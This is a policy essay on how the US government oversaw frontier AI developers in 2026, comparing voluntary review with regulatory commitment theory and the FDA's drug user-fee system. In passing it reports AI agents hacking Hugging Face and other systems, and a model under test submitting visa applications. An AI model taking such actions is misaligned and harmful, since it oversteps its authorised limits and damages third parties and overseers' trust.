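There is good evidence that the request made OpenAI give up something it wanted, since both the company and Altman wrote at the time that they had changed the launch because the government asked. It is harder to establish why OpenAI agreed. The think tank is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, which seems likely. But OpenAI also had a testing agreement with CAISI and a Defense Department contract to protect, and it may have shared the government's worries about the model. Even so, a company would find it hard to refuse a government that had just shut down its competitor's models.

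If this is licensing, it lacks the features that normally make a license useful to its holder. A drug company with FDA approval knows what the agency has allowed and which procedures the agency must follow to withdraw that approval. The public learned of OpenAI's approval from a news report, and nothing in the June order would have stopped the government from withdrawing it the following week.

Some of the think tank's worst cases are hypothetical. A president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a rival his family had invested in. He could make a model's release conditional on changes to what it tells users, which would raise constitutional objections. The article offers no evidence that any of this has happened. But because the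 rules are secret, outsiders cannot rule it out, and officials who decided a case fairly would struggle to prove that they had.

Sacks helped to stop the May order because he feared that voluntary review might turn into licensing. The Center for American Progress believes that it did, and wants Congress to write proper rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that if the order were stopped, officials would still get access to frontier models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who had called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless."

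Trump eventually signed an order, but much of what had been predicted happened anyway. The order gave agencies sixty days to write the rules, and in the meantime officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI one at a time.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, after several of them had called for a slower pace of development. He then published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord on "super intelligence" that leaders of six companies signed with him. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.

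The accord contains four commitments, which it calls layers, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes them. The commitments had no dates until the companies met a White House task force on December 3. The table pairs each commitment with the dates Stan lists.

| Layer | What each company promised | Dates agreed in December |
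|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
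| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Trump signed the document too, but its four layers give duties only to companies, not to the government. He said it was "almost like a constitution," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, though constitutions mainly bind governments.

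The imbalance is less troubling here than in the June order. The auditors and internal teams report to each company's own board, so under these four layers the government has no model to review and no deadline for a decision. Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and examine such complex models, but CAISI had already completed more than forty assessments by the spring.

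The accord may still have helped the companies by making a federal AI law less likely. Duball reports that Trump opposes such a law, and a program of outside audits makes it easier for him to argue that the country does not need one. But he did not promise the signatories that there would be no law, and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. The accord also does not shield companies from lawsuits. OpenAI was already facing a class action over an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

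Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4 and put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had to reconcile Cabinet factions that disagreed fiercely about AI, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

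The December dates came without a full definition of the "key areas" that companies have to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. In a binding scheme, a firm could fail a test that it had no chance to read. Here, each company writes its own minimum standards, so the gap matters less to the companies than to the public. A company could meet its January deadline with narrow standards that leave out the risks it finds hardest to control.

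### Were the companies more open with the government?

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that pressure made a company share more. OpenAI gave officials its launch plans, an account of the model's capabilities and information about who would get early access. But the Congressional Research Service notes that an earlier agreement already let the government examine major new OpenAI models before and after release, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. The preview is also weak evidence of candor, because this information was easy to disclose. OpenAI was about to release the model publicly, and officials would soon have learned much of what it told them.

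Companies had reasons to share less. The Congressional Research Service expected that firms in the voluntary scheme might face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own safety testers had found. It also suggested that Congress consider how Anthropic's suspension might affect other companies' compliance. Both points concern incentives, and neither shows that a company withheld information. Public examples would be rare in any case, since a company that withheld information would be unlikely to say so.

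Security warnings from OpenAI staff are one example of bad news that stayed inside a company. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI had ignored these warnings months before the Hugging Face hack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. The public learned of the warnings through leaked internal emails, and it is unclear whether CAISI knew about them. The warnings seem to have come before the June controls, so fear of being treated like Anthropic probably does not explain why they stayed private.

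Anthropic, the company with the most reason to distrust the government, kept disclosing embarrassing incidents after the controls. By September 10 it had revealed a fourth case of hacking by its models, according to CBS News. This counts against the idea that harsh treatment immediately silences a company, but Anthropic had other reasons to disclose the incidents. The victims might have discovered the break-ins themselves, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant warning investors about legal risks.

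In October, the government tried to get companies to report more incidents by threatening them. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Within days the task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

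Such a warning may work for incidents that officials could discover without the company's help, such as false applications arriving at a government office. It is likely to be less effective for incidents that leave no trace outside the lab, because reporting one invites an investigation that the company could probably avoid by keeping quiet.

Counting reports before and after the warning would not answer the question, because a rise could mean that companies had become more open or that their models were misbehaving more often. Too much else changed in 2026, including the hacking incidents, the lawsuits and the new state reporting laws. CAISI's records would be better evidence, because they could show whether developers handed over models earlier or later after June 12 and whether they kept supplying versions with reduced safeguards.

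## Why would a promise from the regulator change how firms behave?

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its own model must decide whether to report it without knowing what officials will do with the report. Once officials have the information, they may see little reason to spare the company that supplied it. Other companies will notice, and they may report fewer faults to a regulator that has promised nothing. They may also spend less on safety, because officials could later demand a different safeguard from the one a firm has already paid for.

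### The commitment problem

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out after people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this problem can arise even when policymakers agree on their goals and know exactly what their actions will do. In one of their examples, a government that wants inventions should promise inventors a temporary monopoly through patents, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. If officials waited until then to decide, they would refuse the patent, and inventors who foresaw this would invent less.

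Their simplest model has two periods. S is the good of society, x₁ and x₂ are what private parties do in each period, and π₂ is the government's policy in the second. Private parties choose x₁ after predicting π₂. A government that waits until the second period to decide picks the π₂ that satisfies this equation:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

It weighs the policy's direct effect on society and its effect through what people do next. A government that could commit itself beforehand would use a longer equation:

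∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added part measures how much the expected policy changed people's earlier behavior, and how much that behavior mattered. If π₂ is the penalty for a fault and x₁ is the firm's decision to report it, an official who already has the report can no longer affect x₁, and so ignores the added part when setting the penalty. But the next firm's decision to report a fault still depends on the penalty it expects.

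Kydland and Prescott were writing mostly about inflation and taxes, so applying their argument to AI regulation extends it. They proposed that governments follow simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and that the rules be slow to change "in all but emergency situations." That exception could make the rules meaningless if officials alone decide what counts as an emergency. The Commerce Department could presumably have described its June export controls on Anthropic as a response to an emergency.

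A binding rule can still be flexible. *Rules vs. Discretion*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers set those responses in advance. For example, an AI regulator could promise to review most reported faults within five days but take longer over any that could help someone build a weapon.

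Governments face a similar temptation with companies that have spent money they cannot get back. *The Institutions of Regulation* (Spiller and Tommasi, 2004) describes how this works for utilities. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it will keep operating as long as its revenue covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the cost of the pipes. A politician can therefore force prices down, please voters and still have running water. Companies that expect this either do not invest or build only what will pay for itself quickly, and they skimp on maintenance.

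Azurix paid almost $440 million for a water concession in Argentina's Buenos Aires province in 1999. By the company's account, the province then broke written commitments, including one to adjust prices, and about two years later Azurix decided to give up the concession and seek international arbitration.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that companies could perform well under many different regulatory procedures as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily, and that long-term investment did not happen without such restraint. Five case studies cannot rule out other explanations, but the finding suggests that the form of a promise matters less than whether officials can back out of it.

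Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, discusses what might hold regulators to their promises. Where courts respect contracts, a detailed license can work well, because the government cannot change it alone. Making the regulator independent of politicians is not enough, since an independent agency with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company on its own. Tight limits on officials also make it harder for them to respond to new products and technologies, which would be a serious drawback in AI.

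A promise can also be too generous to last. Jamaica's telephone license guaranteed a very high rate of return and a long monopoly, and Spiller warned that a future government might be tempted to renegotiate it. Chile brought in its new electricity rules while the state still owned the companies, so investors could watch the rules work before buying. An AI regulator could similarly meet its own deadlines on routine reviews for a year or two before asking developers for their most damaging information.

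The comparison with utilities is imperfect. A developer cannot recover the cost of training a model that the government blocks, but unlike a water company, it may be able to sell its product in another country unless export controls prevent that. AI companies also kept releasing frontier models through the confusion of 2026. The commitment problem probably affects what they tell the government more than whether they build models.

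### Scholz's game of enforcement

A regulator that deals with the same firms repeatedly may not need a formal promise, because its reputation can have the same effect. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both end up worse off if both do. The table gives Scholz's example of a firm and a pollution agency, with the firm's yearly costs in dollars and the pollution the agency prevents in tons.

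| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

Scholz based the figures loosely on two California cases. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more, and more cheaply, than the scrubber the law required. In the other, they fought in court for years, and the firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. The other two outcomes are hypothetical, but the cooperating firm and agency worried about both. That firm sent formal letters about its progress, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

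If the firm and the agency play only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency prevents 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. The firm ends up with $3 million in costs and the agency prevents 75 tons, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons.

Repeated dealings can change a firm's incentive to evade if the agency plays tit for tat, meaning it is flexible with firms that complied in the last round and strict with firms that evaded. Let w be the value today of a dollar received in the next round, which is lower if the firm discounts the future heavily or doubts there will be a next round. The firm's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are r = −2 when both cooperate, t = −1 when it evades a flexible agency, p = −3 when it evades a strict one, and s = −4 when it complies and the agency is strict anyway.

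A firm that always complies gets r/(1 − w) in total, and one that always evades gets t + wp/(1 − w). Complying is better when w is greater than (t − r)/(t − p), which is 0.5 here. Scholz also checked firms that alternate between the two and firms that have already evaded and are thinking of reforming. To cover every case, w must exceed the larger of these two ratios:

(t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)

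Both are also 0.5. Scholz estimated w at about 0.8 for an ordinary company, using a 20 percent cost of capital. At that value, always complying costs the firm $10 million over time, and always evading costs $13 million. If w were 0.4, evading would cost slightly less than complying, at $3 million against $3.3 million.

The result depends on the agency finding out what the firm did. Scholz treated slow detection as a longer round, so if the agency needs two years to learn the truth, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, w falls to about 0.41 at four years, and the firm does better by evading. Concealed faults in an AI model could easily take that long to surface, or never surface at all. A firm close to bankruptcy also cares little about future rounds.

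The agency can spoil cooperation too. In another of Scholz's examples, an agency has $100 to spend on enforcement for each of 100 firms, and spends only $80 on each firm that complies. As more firms comply, it could spend the savings on stricter enforcement against everyone. If all 100 complied, each would face the same $100 of enforcement that evaders faced at the start. A single firm couldn't escape this by evading, because the agency could concentrate its resources on that firm. But the firms might agree to resist together, which would be easier for a handful of frontier developers than for 100 polluters.

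A regulator may use a candid company's openness to demand more from it. Scholz calculated the effect in a separate example where cooperation required w to be above 0.67. The requirement rose to 0.92 if the agency got better at finding problems only in cooperative firms, adding $150 to each one's costs of $9,400. It fell to 0.23 if the agency instead let cooperative firms meet its goals by methods that cost 10 percent less. A regulator's promise not to exploit cooperation could therefore matter a good deal, even though the size of the effect comes from made-up numbers.

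Politics can have a similar effect. If flexibility won the pollution agency political support worth 26 tons to it, the agency would be flexible with everyone, and firms would evade freely. Scholz called this the enforcement equivalent of capture. After a well-publicized disaster, for instance, political pressure could instead make the agency strict with everyone. Firms that merely expect the rules to turn against them have less reason to cooperate now.

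Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for cooperation, since there are few companies and they release models often. When Scholz wrote, each inspector at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, covered 1,515 sites, compared with 77 for inspectors in the FDA's food processing and storage division. The FDA division had a more cooperative reputation. But tit for tat works partly because firms can easily recognize it, and developers cannot recognize a strategy in an unpublished framework. Scholz presented the model as untested and called for studies of how real agencies and firms behave.

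### A ladder of penalties

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, built on the same idea but replaced the two settings of Scholz's agency, flexible and strict, with an enforcement pyramid of many levels. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes it, the regulator first explains the purpose of a rule and tries to persuade the firm. It can then move up to warning letters and civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or loss of the firm's license.

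The pyramid includes a promise of mild treatment for firms that correct themselves early, but it also needs a convincing threat at the top. Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can more easily take a gentle approach when they have severe sanctions available as well as a range of milder ones. Scholz cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the US agency that controlled prices during the Second World War. Bowles thought about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would obey none, and the other 75 percent would obey if they believed the government would punish that 5 percent.

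Making the top penalty ever larger may not help much. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kangas, 2023) models a large population in which tit-for-tat players compete with players who never cooperate. Cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators starts above a tipping point, and each increase in the punishment for defectors lowers that point by less than the one before. The model doesn't include a regulator, so it applies to enforcement only by analogy.

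A voluntary scheme like Trump's June order has few of the lower enforcement steps. Officials can ask for a model, and if the company refuses, their next option may be as drastic as the controls that took Anthropic's models offline. A threat that severe can get a company to hand over what officials ask for, but it doesn't let them offer a mild penalty in exchange for volunteering something else.

### When does reporting pay?

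Economists have also studied what discount would persuade a firm to report its own violation. If the regulator would discover the violation with probability q and then impose a fine F, staying silent costs the firm qF on average. Reporting is cheaper if the regulator charges slightly less than qF to firms that come forward. Breaking the rule still costs nearly as much as before, so firms have about the same reason to comply.

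Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of reducing penalties for people who report their own violations. The authorities don't have to spend money detecting those people, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. By this logic, the regulator doesn't need to offer full immunity. Full immunity can also weaken deterrence, because a firm could cut corners, wait to see whether anything went wrong, and then report the violation without penalty.

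A fine may be the smallest cost of reporting a fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI developer discovers a fault just before launch. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that the government will find the fault and fine it $1 million, an average cost of $0.2 million. If it reports the fault, it gets full immunity from the fine, but the government delays the launch for 30 days to investigate, which costs the developer $1 million a day. Reporting therefore costs $30 million, 150 times as much as staying silent.

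Immunity is nearly worthless here because it removes the fine, while the main cost of disclosure is the delay. Better detection would not solve the problem either, because a firm certain to be caught would still pay only $1 million for staying silent. To make disclosure the less expensive choice, the fine would have to exceed $150 million or the delay would have to last less than five hours. The table shows these and other changes.

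| Change to the invented example | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $0.2 million | Silence |
| Detection is certain | $30 million | $1 million | Silence |
| Fine rises to $160 million | $30 million | $32 million | Reporting |
| Delay after a report falls to 5 days | $5 million | $0.2 million | Silence |
| Firms caught hiding a fault also lose 30 days | $30 million | $6.2 million | Silence |
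| 5 days lost after a report, 30 if caught | $5 million | $6.2 million | Reporting |

Real penalties fall on both sides of these thresholds. California's maximum equals the fine in the example. The EU's maximum rises with turnover and would exceed $150 million for any company with more than $5 billion in turnover.

In the last row, the result is the same without a huge fine, because the candid firm loses much less time than the one that gets caught. In Scholz's model, too, cooperation depends on the difference between how the agency treats cooperative and evasive firms, so raising every penalty by the same amount has no effect. For an AI regulator, a short review clock for reported faults could therefore encourage candor more than immunity from fines would.

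The firm must also believe the promise. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance that the regulator will keep to the 5 days and a 20 percent chance that the review will take 30. Reporting then costs $10 million on average, so staying silent is once again cheaper. The firm would have to be about 95 percent sure that the regulator would keep its word before it chose to report. It might not be that confident in a goal that officials can drop without consequence.

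The calculation leaves out factors that could favor reporting, such as lawsuits from people the fault might injure and employees who might leak the truth. It also counts only what the delay costs the firm. If the fault is dangerous, the public needs the government to hold the launch until someone fixes it, so a responsible regulator could not promise five days in every case. The regulator could promise to start at once and to clear the model for launch as soon as it passes a stated test.

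### Fairness

All these models assume that firms calculate costs. A separate argument, known as procedural justice, is that people comply more willingly when they think officials have treated them fairly. They care whether officials listened to their side, applied the same rules to others and explained the decision, even when it went against them. If so, reasons and appeals would be valuable in themselves, as well as for helping a firm predict the next decision. A company has no sense of fairness, so any effect must come through its staff, such as an engineer deciding whether to mention an odd test result to a government evaluator.

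*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) makes a related argument about responsive regulation. Drawing on earlier theory and ethnographic studies of compliance, it hypothesizes that escalating penalties will work as intended only if regulators can keep the law in line with what the people they regulate think is right. Those people need to support the law's content, accept the authority of whoever made it and agree that the conduct it punishes is blameworthy. Many people would think that punishing a company for a fault it volunteered fails the last condition.

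Scholz doubted that a sense of duty could explain most voluntary compliance, and built his model to show that self-interest alone could produce it. He suspected that moral commitment grows after self-interested cooperation is established, and fades when conditions become unfavorable. Braithwaite thought the disagreement made little difference to policy, since both accounts imply that enforcement should be "contingently tough and forgiving."

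If an agency makes a harsh decision and explains it fully, a firm that only counts costs would use the explanation to predict the next case. A firm whose staff care about fairness might also cooperate more readily next time. If fairness matters, the government lost a chance of readier cooperation by not explaining its June controls on Anthropic, even if the controls were right.

### Gaming

Firms can also exploit a regulator's predictability. Many OSHA inspectors told researchers they had been fooled at least once by a firm that cheated after its good record earned it more relaxed inspections. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that the public could see when a government broke them, but firms can also easily see what a simple rule fails to cover. Computing-power thresholds for frontier models have this weakness, and a published safety test would too.

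Scholz argued that a regulator using tit for tat can let firms understand its strategy, because they learn only that evasion will bring retaliation, which is what the agency wants them to know. This reasoning applies to how the regulator responds to misconduct, but not to how it detects misconduct, since a firm that knows the detection methods can avoid them. That supports De Mooy's idea of publishing the rules but not the tests, and suggests publishing penalties and discounts as well.

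A firm could also exploit a safe harbor by reporting many trivial faults to look cooperative, or by hiding a serious one until an investigator was about to find it and then claiming the discount. The regulator can refuse the discount once an investigation has begun, but a firm that reports in good faith may not know about the investigation. If officials can decide afterward that the report came too late, the firm is again relying on their discretion.

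## How does the FDA's bargain with drug companies work?

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, the FDA promises drug companies an answer by a set date, and the companies pay for much of the reviewing. The act expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the agency and the industry have to renegotiate regularly. This resembles Scholz's repeated game, in which each side knows there will be another round.

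### What each side gives

A company that submitted a drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2025 paid the FDA $4.3 million, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Companies also paid an annual program fee of just over $400,000. When it sent the current deal to Congress, the Biden administration estimated that the fees would average about $1.4 billion a year, according to its letter in the Congressional Record. By law, this money can supplement but not replace what Congress gives the FDA for drug review.

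The FDA sets out its side of the exchange in a goals letter, which it negotiates with industry representatives. The latest round of negotiation took more than a year. The law also requires the FDA to consult others, and in 2025 the agency invited patient and consumer groups, health professionals and academics to take part (FDA, 2025). The agency then publishes a draft, takes comments and sends the result to Congress, which decides the final wording, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress has renewed the user fee act six times, most recently in 2022, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a history by the biotechnology trade group BIO.

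After the FDA missed several goal dates in 2025, then-commissioner Marty Makary emphasized that they were only targets, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets*. Drug companies have leverage mainly as a group, because the FDA needs a new law every five years to keep collecting the fees.

### The review clock

The main review-time goals in the FDA's current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, are to "review and act on" 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications, which are for drugs that could greatly improve treatment, within six. For a drug with an active ingredient that the FDA has not approved before, the review time is counted from the end of a 60-day filing period, in which the agency checks whether the application is complete, so the company waits about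 twelve months from submission for a standard decision and about eight for a priority one.

The FDA may refuse to file an incomplete application. The company can insist on a review anyway, but it then loses most of the usual benefits. The agency generally will not ask it questions or read its corrections, and will review any later resubmission only "as available resources permit."

The FDA meets its deadline by sending a complete action letter, whether or not it approves the drug. If it refuses, the letter is called a complete response letter and must list the specific deficiencies and, where appropriate, what the company should do to fix them. A reviewer with unresolved doubts can therefore meet the deadline by refusing the drug and explaining why. Under the rule De Mooy proposes for AI, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the government ran out of time. FDA reviewers may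 still feel pressure to approve a drug near the deadline, which could affect safety.

If the date passes without a decision, the company still cannot sell the drug. In effect, the FDA gets an extension with no fixed end, and the delay hurts the company and the patients waiting for the drug. Because its target is 90 percent, the FDA can also miss one company's date and still keep its promise to the industry.

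### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose the FDA received a standard application for a new drug on January 5, 2026. The table gives the dates that would follow from the goals letter if the agency did not consult an outside advisory committee.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By November 5, 2025 | The company and the FDA meet and agree on what a complete application will contain |
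| January 5, 2026 | The FDA receives the application |
| February 4 | Last day for minor parts that the FDA has agreed to accept late |
| March 6 | The filing period ends and the ten-month clock starts |
| March 20 | The FDA has told the company about any problems it noticed during filing, and when it plans its internal mid-cycle meeting |
| Within about two weeks of the mid-cycle meeting | The FDA phones the company to report significant issues and safety concerns |
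| By October 6 | The two sides meet to discuss major deficiencies |
| By November 5 | The FDA aims to have finished its inspections |
| By November 11 | The FDA aims to have described any studies it expects to require after approval |
| January 6, 2027 | Decision due |

The inspection goal leaves the company two months to fix any problems inspectors find. With priority status, a decision on the same application would have been due in early September 2026.

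The FDA can push back its decision date by three months if the company sends in a major amendment, such as a report of a large new clinical study. It can do this only once in each review cycle, and only rarely if the new information could not lead to approval in that cycle. An extension is often better for the company than a refusal. In the example, an extension would move the decision to April 6, 2027. If the FDA instead refused the drug in January and the company needed three months to respond, the agency would have up to six more months to review a substantial resubmission, so the answer might not come until October.

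Elamipretide, Stealth BioTherapeutics' treatment for a rare genetic disease called Barth syndrome, shows the limits of this protection. The FDA had set a decision date of January 29, 2025. It then treated additional data from the company as a major amendment and moved the date to April 29, Gibson Dunn reports. The agency missed that date and did not set another, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA misses another approval decision target date*.

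### Meetings and agreements before the application

By the time a company applies for approval, it may have spent years on trials that the FDA could reject as badly designed. The goals letter therefore includes deadlines for advice during development. If a drug's development has stalled, the agency aims to answer a meeting request within 14 days and hold the meeting within 30. The target is 60 days for a meeting that precedes a first human trial or an application, and 75 for most others. The agency also aims to send minutes within 30 days, so that both sides have a record of what they agreed and disagreed about.

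The FDA phased in some of these commitments. For two newer kinds of meeting, one on narrow questions and the other on novel problems early in development, it aimed to meet the deadline half the time in fiscal year 2023, with the goal rising by ten percentage points a year to 90 percent in 2027. The agency and the industry also agreed to set no formal public targets for some work so that the FDA could respond to unexpected health needs.

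Companies can rely only partly on the advice they get at these meetings, because the FDA generally treats it as a recommendation that reflects its current thinking. A special protocol assessment gives them a firmer commitment. The company submits its plan for a trial, called a protocol, with specific questions about whether it is adequate. The FDA replies in writing within 45 days and explains any disagreement. These assessments cover trials that will be the main evidence that a drug works, as well as certain studies of cancer risk and product stability. For a late-stage trial, the company must first meet with the reviewing division so that officials understand the drug's background.

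For example, a company might ask whether a trial of a heart drug could use hospital admissions as its measure of success. If the FDA agrees to the design and analysis, and the trial then confirms the company's hypothesis, the agency accepts the data as part of the main basis for approval. It does not promise to approve the drug, and could still reject it because of side effects or problems at the factory.

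The FDA may go back on the agreement only if "public health concerns unrecognized at the time" become evident. This exception is narrower than Kydland and Prescott's allowance for emergencies. A new official's preference for a different trial is not grounds for reopening the agreement. The exception still leaves room for argument, since FDA officials decide whether a concern is serious enough and whether anyone had recognized it before. A company can appeal to more senior officials, who aim to answer within 30 days and must give reasons if they deny the appeal.

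### Did the fees make reviews faster?

When Congress passed the act, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. In 1992, other countries approved 70 percent of new medicines before the United States did, whereas the United States now approves about 70 percent first.

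The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the act, calls this transformation a direct result of PDUFA. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but these figures cannot show how much of it the fees caused. They compare an average with a median, and a few very slow reviews can greatly raise an average. The order in which countries approve a drug also depends on where its maker applies first and how fast foreign regulators work. Even a perfect comparison of review times before and after 1992 would not separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines, because the two began together. An AI regulator would want to know which mattered more, since a legislature can impose a deadline without funding it.

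The medians suggest that the review goals shape the agency's work. They almost exactly match the time the goals allow, which is two months for filing plus ten or six months for review, so reviewers apparently use most of the time they have.

The money has paid for more staff, and the FDA has taken on more duties in return. The 2022 deal funded 352 new positions in the drug and biologics centers, 53 percent more than the 230 in the previous deal, according to *PDUFA VII’s Big Commitments* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The agreement also grew 54 percent longer, which Pink Sheet calls "goal inflation." Some of the new employees were therefore needed to keep new promises, not to review applications faster.

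### Did early meetings make companies more open?

There is much less evidence on whether the meetings changed what companies told the agency. The FDA's goals measure how quickly it answers a request or holds a meeting, not whether a company raised a problem it could have kept quiet about or whether its application was better afterward.

A special protocol assessment gives a company a reason to share its trial plans early, because the FDA makes a fairly firm commitment in return. But sharing them is weak evidence of candor, because the company would have to describe the trial in its application anyway.

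The meetings have not eliminated avoidable refusals. The Chamber complains that the FDA still sends too many complete response letters for drugs it eventually approves, and says manufacturing problems are a leading cause even when the clinical data are strong. Companies may find it easier to ask whether a trial design is sound than to volunteer that a factory is not ready, or earlier meetings may have concentrated on trials and left too little time for factories. The proposed deal for 2028 to 2032 would add a meeting about manufacturing three to six months before a company applies, and another after an inspection finds serious problems.

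Better evidence may eventually come from outside assessments. The FDA (2025) announced a contractor's report on one part of the exchange, the questions that reviewers send companies about product quality. The proposed deal would pay for a broader study of how the FDA and companies communicate during a drug's first review, and of how to reduce refusals and missed dates. The final report is due by March 31, 2032, forty years after the original act, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin.

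### The capture objection

User fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's annual budget, RAPS reports. The agency might hesitate to disappoint the companies it oversees because they supply so much of its money. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, had previously worried that the fees gave the industry too much influence, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amid FDA tumult, agency misses decision deadline on Novavax's COVID shot*.

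The industry also helps write the goals by which it judges the agency. During the 2026 negotiations, industry representatives proposed a change to the draft letter and the agency accepted it, according to minutes the FDA published. At a public meeting in September, a senior vice president of BIO was scheduled to present the proposed changes to drug review alongside the director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs (FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026)).

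The FDA consulted patient and consumer groups separately, which gave them less influence. In April 2026, when negotiations were nearly over, some participants told officials that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). They objected that the deal had no measures of public health outcomes, and that independent researchers could not attend meetings between the agency and industry about drugs already on the market. The FDA replied that the changes refined existing practices and would not compromise its standards. After the final negotiating session, the groups asked whether the agency would publish the proposed changes to the law as well as the letter, and officials agreed only to consider it, according to the FDA's May minutes.

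Defenders of the system can point out that a company's fee pays for a decision, not an approval, since a refusal with reasons also meets the goal. No single company can easily threaten to withhold its fee, because it would have to give up its own application. Congress can change the deal or reject it. The process is also fairly open compared with the US government's AI framework. The FDA published minutes showing that industry proposed wording for the goals letter, whereas outsiders had to sue in September 2026 for records of the AI rules.

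These replies are a good answer to the charge that companies buy approvals, but they are less convincing on what the deal measures. The main review goals concern speed, so a ten-month review that missed a dangerous side effect would count the same as one that caught it. The fees also pay for monitoring drugs after approval, and the proposed deal would continue that funding. But if the FDA fell behind, companies could cite the percentage of reviews finished on time, while patients worried about safety would have no comparable figure.

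### Staff cuts and missed dates

In March 2025 Kennedy announced 10,000 layoffs across his department, including 3,500 full-time FDA employees, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's 'heavy workload' blamed for delays to KalVista's angioedema drug approval decision*. FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025) cites a Bloomberg Law report in which reviewers said they were covering for departed leaders without support staff, and one called the situation "chaotic." It also cites a Reuters report that the agency had dismissed most of its user fee negotiators just as a new round of negotiations was due to start.

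That spring, the FDA missed its decision dates for a Novavax COVID-19 vaccine, elamipretide and a new use of GSK's drug Nucala. In June, the FDA told KalVista Pharmaceuticals to expect a delay in the decision on its treatment for a dangerous inherited disease, blaming "heavy workload and limited resources." This appeared to be the first time that staff cuts had forced the FDA to extend a review, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts cause FDA to delay decision on hereditary disease drug* (2025).

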